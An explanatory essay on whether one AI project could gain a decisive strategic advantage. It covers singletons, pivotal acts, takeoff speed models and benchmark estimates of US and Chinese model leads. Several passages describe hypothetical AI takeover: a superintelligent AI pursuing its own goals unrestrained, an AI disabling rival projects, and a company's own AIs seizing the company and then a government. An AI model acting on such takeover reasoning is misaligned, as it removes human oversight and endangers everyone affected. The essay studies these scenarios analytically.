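# The decisive strategic advantage assumption behind classic AI safety success stories

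## What is the assumption, and which plans for safe AI rest on it?

The decisive strategic advantage assumption is the belief that one careful AI project will get so far ahead that no rival can threaten it, and that it will then have time to proceed slowly. It belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Many of the field's early accounts of a good outcome, from roughly 2000 to the mid-2010s, had a single winner, usually a small and conscientious team. The accounts differed over what the winner should do with its position, but they mostly agreed that it would get ahead first and then be careful.

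The assumption matters because making AI safe takes time. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI far more capable than people and be sure that it will do what its makers intend (the alignment problem). A team that stops to work on this while others carry on will fall behind, unless its lead is big enough that it can stop and still stay ahead. Without such a lead, anybody who favors a slow path has to explain why less careful projects won't build such an AI first.

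### How much is decisive?

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with AI far beyond the human level. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's definition: a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Neither the company with the best product nor the country with the strongest army meets this definition. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, what counts as sufficient also depends on the era, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry distinguishes domination from the mere ability to destroy. To dominate, an actor may also need to be safe from present and future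 attacks.

The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a useful test of whether a technological lead can be decisive. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the commenter JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it. Neither view can be proved, but if it is unclear whether a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built would have been decisive, the claim that a lead of some months in a commercial technology would be decisive needs substantial argument.

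A decisive strategic advantage has to be held by an actor, such as a firm or a government. All the copies of one AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity, but nobody would hold a decisive strategic advantage if thousands of firms and governments each controlled their own copies. Grace calls this wide distribution the usual outcome for new technologies.

Such an actor might use its advantage to build a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A superintelligent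 machine could also be a singleton, and people might hardly notice it in daily life if it only guaranteed security.

Singletons of every kind can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. They appeal to people working on AI safety because a singleton can forbid dangerous AI and enforce the ban. Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes bad, there are no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, as there are when an ordinary state goes bad.

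An actor could hold a decisive advantage and decline to use it, and states could form a singleton by treaty with nobody ahead. The classic accounts link decisive advantage to a singleton through a claim Bostrom had already made in 2005, that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

How long a head start has to be to prove decisive depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Suppose two projects are six months apart and each project's AI doubles in capability at a fixed rate. If a doubling takes a year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If a doubling takes a month, it is 64 times as capable. A six-month lead could be an ordinary commercial lead in a slow takeoff but perhaps a decisive one in a fast takeoff, which is a large part of why Bostrom thought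 a single frontrunner plausible.

### Size, durability and spendability

The assumption packs three conditions into one, and each can fail while the others hold.

*Size* means that the lead must be long enough. As a crude model, let L be the leader's head start, D the delay that safety work adds, and A the time the leader then needs to put its AI to use. The leader finishes before a rival arrives only if L is greater than D + A. A project that is twelve months ahead, spends eight months on safety work and needs six more to act is two months short. Nobody knows how long D would be for a system that doesn't exist yet, and it may be years.

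*Durability* means that the lead must hold or grow while the leader is relying on it. The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company working at that level. Rivals can get most of the things that keep a lab there. One is *compute*, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with models, which a rival with enough money can buy. Another is the lab's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them has the leader's best system, though not its staff or its chips. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. Ideas also spread to rivals. In Grace's summary, Bostrom lists this spread among the factors that determine how wide the gap becomes, along with the chance that a government regulates the leader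 or seizes its winnings.

*Spendability* means that the leader must be able to slow down without losing the lead. Safety researchers use *pacing* to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A lead can be long and durable and still be useless for pacing. If a lab stays a year ahead only by working at full speed, its lead starts to shrink as soon as it slows down. Its investors or its government may not let it slow down. The lab also has to know that it is ahead, and roughly by how much, to judge how cautious it can be.

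### Five success stories

A *success story* is a scenario in which a given line of AI safety work helps bring about a good outcome. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in AI safety debates, compared five of them. Dai collected scenarios already in circulation rather than proposing plans, and listed them in roughly the order they had come up. Safety researchers tended to describe their goals in similar phrases while meaning different things, and Dai thought that asking for the whole scenario would reveal the differences.

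- In the Sovereign Singleton story, an autonomous AI far more intelligent than people takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. An older name for such a system is Friendly AI.
- The Pivotal Tool is an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks. Its operators use it for a *pivotal act*, a limited but drastic action (such as disabling all rival AI projects) that greatly improves the odds of a good outcome, and it then stops and waits for instructions.
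- A Corrigible Contender, "corrigible" meaning open to correction, has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on the short-term preferences of some person or group. It competes for resources and influence with similar AIs that serve other users, and with any AIs that have escaped human direction.
- In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, world powers agree to limit AI development or deployment, which gives researchers time to work out how to build something both safe and very capable. Meanwhile people use weaker, relatively safe AIs to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems.
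- In the Research Assistant story, a project with some lead builds AIs that help with its research, or that earn money for more compute and more staff, and so turns a small lead into a larger one. This is a way into one of the other stories and has no ending of its own.

Dai left out two obvious combinations, a Corrigible Singleton and a Sovereign Contender. Both are possible because the kind of AI and the number of winners are separate questions.

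Dai then rated the stories on seven measures. Three of them concern the lead and what might replace it.

| Success story | Capability advantage required over competing AIs | Tolerates a loss of capability for the sake of safety | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | None | No | No |
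| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Some | No |

Safety measures often leave an AI weaker than an unsafe one that somebody else could build with the same resources and technology. A "Yes" in the column on lost capability means that the story can succeed despite this. Every story with a "Yes" there also has either a "High" to its left or a "Yes" to its right. If a project accepts a slower or weaker AI, its rivals can build a stronger one in the meantime, so the project needs either a lead too large for them to overcome or an agreement that they won't try.

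The Corrigible Contender has neither, so it has to be about as capable as its unsafe competitors, and the measures that make it safe can put it at almost no disadvantage. Dai accordingly rated the difficulty of its safety problems "High", against "Medium" for the Pivotal Tool. In effect, the lead makes the technical problem easier. This doesn't hold for the Sovereign Singleton, which Dai rated "Very High", presumably because an AI that runs the world without supervision must have the right values from the start.

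The Research Assistant story falls in between. It needs only a small initial advantage, but that advantage has to grow, so the story depends more on how long the advantage lasts than on how large it is at first.

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whom Dai credited with the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, did not fully accept the entry on global coordination. Shah called coordination a free variable. In Shah's view, the world may not need a strong agreement if norm-following AIs are competitive with unsafe ones, but it will need one if powerful unsafe AI is very easy to build. This fits the table, since Shah would drop the agreement only if making AI safe did little to reduce its competitiveness.

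Dai also asked whether each story assumes that only a small number of people have access to the safe AI. Four of the five do, all except the Corrigible Contender, which makes those four vulnerable to a leak of the AI's weights.

These ratings are one person's judgments, and Dai described several of them as subjective. They record what each story needs, not whether those conditions are likely to hold. People also disagreed about how much the choice of story matters for research. One commenter thought most technical safety work was at such an early stage that it could contribute to most of the stories. Dai agreed to some extent, but replied that particular scenarios motivate a lot of the work, and gave the example of designing safe "oracles" (AIs that only answer questions), which makes sense mainly for the Pivotal Tool. If Dai is right, a mistaken assumption about leads would misdirect research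 as well as forecasts.

### The plans behind the first two stories

The two stories that need a high advantage resemble the successive plans of a real organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded in 2000 under another name by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) describes MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building a world-altering Friendly AI. People who followed MIRI at the time disagree over how literally to take this. Dai first wrote that the AI was meant to take over the world, then softened the wording after a discussion with other forum members. One commenter remembered the world-running AI mostly as a test case for thought experiments, but accepted that it had once been an actual plan. But Dai's post also cites a passage from the period according to which Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least,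 a functional equivalent", creating the Friendly AI.

By 2016 the aim had changed or was changing. In a comment on *What Just Happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment*, Dai describes MIRI as moving from Friendly AI towards a task-directed system that would perform a pivotal act. Dai also quotes in the comments, from an AI-compiled timeline, a November 2017 strategy update in which MIRI aimed for an aligned AI with only the minimal capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk.

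The new plan required much less of the AI's values, because a machine that does one job and stops doesn't need a full specification of what people care about, but it still needed as big a lead. Dai's table has "High" for both stories. A team that means to stop every other AI project has to get there first and be strong enough to make it work. Yudkowsky has since given up on the race altogether. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build.

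### What a pivotal act would leave behind

MIRI's researchers deliberately kept the definition of a pivotal act narrow. They wanted a term for actions that change the basic situation, and they worried that people would stretch it to cover their own useful but ordinary projects. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal. A machine that can only prove theorems chosen in advance would not be pivotal either, even if its proofs helped mathematics and mathematics helped safety research, because the world would be in the same danger afterward. Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered events that ruin the future, but researchers now use it only for good ones.

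In one standard example, the AI prevents any hostile superintelligence from emerging, for instance by disabling the hardware of rival projects. In another, it builds a device that scans the brains of about fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. One calendar month would give them more than 800 years to solve alignment. The team needs to be the first to have such a device, but after that even a short lead gives the researchers centuries to work without hurry.

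In the comments on Dai's 2019 list, Dai and a commenter disagreed about what happens next. The commenter held that once an AI has shut down all hostile projects, alignment can take years or decades more, because researchers will be working in a much safer environment. Dai agreed that the environment would be safer but questioned whether it would be much safer. The team would now own an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, which many people and governments would want to get hold of, and the team's unilateral action would have destabilized world politics. Dai asked what the next steps would be. The commenter answered that an action that fails to improve the odds enough might not qualify as a pivotal act. That is correct by definition, but it doesn't answer Dai's question, because somebody still has to show that an action with a good enough aftermath exists.

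David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected to a different entry. Dai had rated the Pivotal Tool's reliance on "human safety" as high, meaning that the story depends heavily on the people in charge having sound judgment and decent motives. Krueger thought it should be low. He imagined a highly competent and safety-conscious team asking its AI for a way to shut down unsafe projects for the foreseeable future while disrupting the existing order as little as possible. Another commenter defended Dai's rating, replying that Krueger was estimating how likely the people were to go wrong, which is separate from how much depends on them. People with a tool that obeys commands face temptation every time they use it. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Krueger's scenario works only if the people are assumed to be trustworthy from the start.

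In 2025, Dai raised a blunter objection. A common stand-in for the pivotal act is "burn all the GPUs", the chips used to train most AI models. Dai argued that this wouldn't work because everyone would start building new chips and the race would resume the next day. Yudkowsky had offered the phrase only as a placeholder for an action he kept private, but Dai suspected that action had similar problems. On this view, a single act is not enough because the leader would have to keep suppressing rivals for as long as alignment takes, which begins to look like a singleton.

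A critic in the discussion of *Pivotal Acts Means Something Specific* would drop the term "pivotal act" entirely. The critic argues that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and leads people towards heroic ones, although people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

A commenter on Dai's 2025 post also defended the plan. If a team had a solution, had checked it several times and had settled how to govern the result through a sane and moral process, the commenter would want it to go ahead, even if that meant burning GPUs. Dai doubted that a small team working fast and in secret could meet those conditions. Cryptographers have published security proofs for anyone to attack, and some of the systems still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof had rested on a wrong assumption. Dai preferred scrutiny by thousands of top researchers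 over years or decades. But opening a project to that scrutiny would show rivals how to catch up, so a team that wanted to keep its lead would have to rely on its own staff to find their mistakes.

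## Why did early writers expect one project to pull far ahead?

Early writers expected one project to pull far ahead mainly because they expected takeoff to be very short. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* begins its history of the idea with the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing machines, and so could design a still better one. Safety researchers now call this *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized Good's idea in the 1990s. Yudkowsky, who began warning about superintelligence around 2001, thought a takeoff of this kind might last days or even hours.

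Such estimates fit the kind of AI people had in mind. Yudkowsky and others pictured a program that programmers write out explicitly, like an old chess engine, and that could go through new versions of itself very quickly. Today's large language models take a long time to train. The essay therefore predicts a takeoff of months to years if present methods continue, and argues that this makes a decisive advantage less likely.

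### The lag and the takeoff

Bostrom made the argument about leads explicit in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* by comparing the lag between a frontrunner and its nearest follower with the duration of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly have finished before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, perhaps without any of them getting far enough ahead to dominate. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

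To estimate the lag, Bostrom looked at past technology races. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the technique, and Europeans took over a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. But knowledge now spreads much faster, so he gave more weight to six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap in months |
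|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technology. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The six gaps in the table average about 26 months, but three were four months or less and the other three were at least three years, so the table is more useful for showing the range of lags than for estimating a typical one.

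Six races between the same two superpowers are also weak evidence about software companies. As Bostrom acknowledged, a bomb test or a rocket launch has a date, whereas developers release software in installments and competing programs seldom do exactly the same things. He used cryptography as an example that didn't require heavy equipment. Academics discovered two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that cryptographers in a British intelligence agency had known them since the early 1970s. The lag was again several years, though the academics didn't know they were in a race.

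Many of the followers in the table used espionage and published information, so these lags remained despite a good deal of copying. Bostrom thought that globalization and surveillance might shorten lags further but would not eliminate them. Some projects would happen to have better staff or ideas, and a rival that had chosen a worse approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter on Grace's summary of the chapter, questioned this last point, asking why a government that had the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another commenter, DanielFilan, suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These are reasons to expect some delay, but not obviously a delay of many months.

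### A six-month lag in three takeoffs

Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and both projects need the same time to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Time is measured from the start of the leader's takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Leader finishes | The follower at that moment | Follower finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | After 1 week | 25 weeks away from starting | After 27 weeks |
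| Eighteen months | After 18 months | 12 months in, two-thirds of the way | After 24 months |
| Ten years | After 120 months | 114 months in, 95 percent of the way | After 126 months |

The leader finishes six months before the follower in every row, but the slower the takeoff, the less of it the follower has left at that point. After the one-week takeoff, the leader has the world's only superintelligence, and the follower hasn't yet built an AI as capable as a person. After the ten-year takeoff, the two are nearly level. In all three cases, a leader that wants to be careful has six months to do so, unless it first uses its AI to stop the follower.

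The eighteen-month case depends on whether progress is steady. Bostrom expected it to speed up after a point he called the *crossover*, where the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leader is again six months ahead. The leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared the projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, with the gap widening once the leader is over the top.

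Suppose a takeoff lasts for time T, a fraction f of it comes after the crossover, and the leader has a head start of L. Counting from the leader's start, the leader finishes at T and the follower reaches the crossover at L + (1 − f)T, so the leader finishes before the follower's crossover if L is greater than fT. If a quarter of the takeoff comes after the crossover, as in Bostrom's example, a six-month lead is enough for any takeoff shorter than two years. In the eighteen-month case, the leader finishes six weeks before the follower's crossover. In the ten-year case, the follower passes the crossover two years before the leader finishes.

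So a lead only has to be long relative to the last, fast stretch of the takeoff, which makes a decisive advantage easier to get than the simple comparison suggests. But the conclusion now depends on how short that stretch is, and Bostrom had illustrative models of this but no data.

### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Bostrom expected imitation to narrow leads. He compared it to the wind that a leading cyclist pushes against while the riders behind are sheltered. *Drafting*, in this metaphor, is any way a follower advances with less effort because a leader is ahead of it. The leader can help its rivals without revealing any secrets, since a successful demonstration shows that the result is achievable, and rivals who fear falling behind will try harder.

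But Bostrom thought that a follower that fell too far behind might stop benefiting from the leader's advances, because the leader's new methods may not work on the follower's older systems. A leader that is far enough ahead might also be able to stop its own leaks or sabotage its competitors. If this is right, leads tend to shrink when they are short but grow when they are very long.

He saw a further advantage for projects that an AI runs by itself. Companies get less efficient as they grow, and they have trouble keeping secrets because employees quit, bear grudges or take bribes. The parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own. But until the AI took over, the leading project would have the same staff problems as any other.

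Bostrom thought the winning AI project could be far smaller than the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. He wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, and he couldn't rule out a lone hacker supplying the last missing idea. That description is now outdated, since frontier developers spend billions of dollars on data centers. He also thought that a government that saw a takeoff coming would probably nationalize any promising project on its territory, and that powerful states might steal or destroy projects elsewhere. A small, conscientious team could therefore lose control of its lead to a defense ministry.

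### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive advantage still has to choose to use it. The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favored launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and uranium mining, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies. Some senior American officers advocated a preventive war, but, as *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts, Eisenhower objected that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

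Bostrom listed several reasons why people in such a position hold back. Few governments would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. People also follow moral rules, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned. Conspirators have to fear one another too, because if 60 people out of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. Conquest also usually requires great sacrifices.

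He thought these reasons might not restrain a superintelligent AI that was pursuing its own goals. A large enough lead would also reduce the drawbacks of using it. A country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be more tempted to act than Eisenhower was.

This argument is stronger for AIs that act for themselves than for success stories in which people must decide whether to use the advantage. A careful human team would have most of the reasons for restraint that Bostrom lists. A scrupulous team would feel them more strongly than most, so the project that would be safest with a decisive advantage may also be the least likely to use it.

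### The case for many projects

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, had been arguing since before Bostrom's book against the idea that one project would pull far ahead. He did not dispute that AI could eventually speed up growth a great deal. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said they disagreed about how local the change would be at the start. A single team could win only if some insight made it vastly better than every other team at improving its AI. Hanson thought this unlikely, because innovation usually consists of a few good ideas and a very large number of details that somebody has to get right.

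Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming and that it would involve coal and iron. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone in town submit to him. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of machine intelligence.

Part of the dispute was about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would in effect think in different languages, even about an apple, so a developer would find it easier to let a new system learn everything for itself than to import knowledge from another. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that new technologies start out in many forms and then converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.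 Hanson's prediction has held up better on this point. Developers have converged on large language models, and many start from weights that somebody else has published.

They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where a software company accepts losing some secrets through departing employees because it gains other companies' secrets in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was a side effect rather than a trade, and that he knew of no group of firms that shared research only among themselves. His institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. The one exception Hanson allowed to the rule that sharing is beneficial was a technology with a strong and immediate military use during a war.

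Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the later debate, describes him as taking over the gradualist case from Hanson, whose version is now somewhat less relevant because Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. In a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano had argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Such a group usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. Even in wartime, when selling may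 help the enemy, countries form coalitions and share technology within them until only a handful of blocs remain.

One of Grace's commenters, diegocaleiro, objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, because it could outmatch one well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of all northern hemisphere countries, or steal what others make. Christiano answered that it would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that states would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse. But he conceded that a sudden change in what resources are worth could matter. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they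 were unexpected. He and Bostrom disagreed mostly about how abrupt the changes would be.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a reason to expect gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. By the time anyone has an extremely capable AI, AIs that are almost as capable will already have transformed the economy and the armed forces. A newcomer would then have to get ahead of many well-equipped rivals, rather than a world that had never seen advanced AI.

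### Kokotajlo's case for a winner in a slow takeoff

Christiano expected even a "slow" takeoff to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, accepted this forecast for the sake of argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He still put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

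He argued from military history that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a modern squadron in a dogfight with planes from 30 years before would be limited only by its ammunition. A 30-year lead was therefore decisive in the industrial era. If everything happens 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it happens 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

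Hanson and Christiano had asked how one project could outpace the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which a project can pull ahead of its rivals without outpacing the rest of the world combined. Each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything published. If there are 1,000 public discoveries, and the leader has hoarded 100 more and its nearest rival 60, then the leader can use 1,100 and the rival 1,060. This is true even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more than the leader. Having more discoveries to use also helps the leader make new ones a little faster than its rival, so the gap grows.

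The model works only if the project can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo assumed that research would go 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and successful spying became only slightly more frequent, because people, companies and governments would be much the same as before. If so, a much smaller share of discoveries would leak. He was not very confident of this. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project. As evidence that a lead can survive spying, he noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

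Kokotajlo also assumed that the leader could go about five years without selling its technology. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Christiano thought this underestimated the cost of hoarding, because a company that doesn't sell its inventions will fall behind on compute as its competitors spend their sales income on more research. Kokotajlo came to see that in a booming economy, an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be unable to keep it ahead a few years later. A government might get around this by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project. Dai suggested that a company could instead sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

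Kokotajlo thought AI companies would find it hard to form a coalition, because progress depends on a few very able people who talk face to face. A coalition that did form would count as one more project that might take the lead.

In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing at some point, and leaks and sales cut the front-runner's lead from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that period's speed, six months correspond to only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years his argument requires.

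### The step that failed

While working on a better version of the argument, which he had promised, Kokotajlo found that in the original he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed this serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the claim that a leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years of takeoff.

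Suppose that the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks, and that the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival will need three years to reach the leader's present level, which is the *forward-looking gap*. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival will gain 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months to reach that level. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

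Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, a project's lead in time stays constant if every project hoards everything. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. In that case, unless other factors strongly favor the leader, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

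One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought a model along those lines would probably be better than his own. With the numbers above, a project would need a lead of 3,000 ideas, whether that took thirty years at 100 ideas a year or three years at 1,000 a year. A leader with a hoard of 300 ideas would have a tenth of the lead it needed at either speed. Faster research, which was supposed to make short leads decisive, would then help the leader only insofar as it allowed the hoard to grow.

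Another reader thought the flaw mattered little, since a slow takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the more this automatic shrinking works against any leader.

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years at the right moment would probably be decisive, and that such leads are fairly common in technology. He also still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. And he still expected leaks to speed up less than research, which he thought made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, though he couldn't tell whether this would outweigh the effect of leads getting shorter.

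Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some foul play, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

### What each argument predicts about leads

These arguments lead to different expectations about AI developers, and some of them can be checked before any takeoff.

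- If Bostrom is right, the nearest follower will usually be a few months to a few years behind. The gap in capability will widen when progress accelerates, and followers who are far behind will find it harder to copy the leader than those who are close.
- If Hanson and Christiano are right, several projects will stay close together at the frontier. The leader will sell access to its technology, its methods will spread, and no project will account for more than a small part of overall progress. Any large and lasting gap will be between countries or blocs.
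- Kokotajlo's original argument requires the leading companies to stop sharing their methods and to live on outside money or on sales that reveal nothing. Leaks must not keep pace with research, and the lead in time has to hold steady or grow as research speeds up.
- On Kokotajlo's corrected view, the lead in time will shrink as general progress speeds up, unless one project does something like 30 percent of the important research itself.

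## How long are the leads that have been measured?

Most estimates put the best publicly available American models roughly four to ten months ahead of the best Chinese and open-weight models. Leads among the top American companies are usually less than three months. Bostrom expected the nearest follower to be a few months to a few years behind. The lead over China is near the bottom of that range, and the leads among American companies are mostly at or below the bottom. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, which have become more important during 2026.

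### From test scores to months

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of overall capability, because a model can be strong at programming and weak at mathematics, and because scores stop differing much between the best models once they get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one score. Most of the estimates below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from the research group Epoch AI.

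*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains how the scale works. Each model gets a capability score, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A program looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the available scores, so models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. On this scale, GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, has about 126 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

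The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. It is measured from the last date on which the leader's best score was no higher than the follower's current best. People usually mean this gap when they call a lab "six months behind." The *forward-looking gap* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can only be forecast until the follower gets there.

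For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. Kimi K3 came out 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, so the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used the highest-scoring American model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 161 points. Anthropic announced the model on April 7. If Chinese models stay on their trend, they will reach 161 points around March 7, 2027. That is 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months, and just under eight months after the release of Kimi K3.

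The two gaps differ whenever the leader and the follower move at different speeds. If the follower is V points behind, the backward-looking gap is roughly V divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking gap is roughly V divided by the follower's speed. For example, if the follower is 6 points behind, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward-looking gap is about five months and the forward-looking gap is about seven. A leader considering a pause for safety work needs to know the forward-looking gap, because that is how long the follower would take to catch up during the pause, but nearly all published figures are for the backward-looking gap.

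### China and the open-weight models

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged on each day up to December 2025. It took the best Chinese model available that day and counted back to the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

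Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is almost the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been three months behind closed models on average since January 2023. Its estimate for January to late May 2026 was four months.

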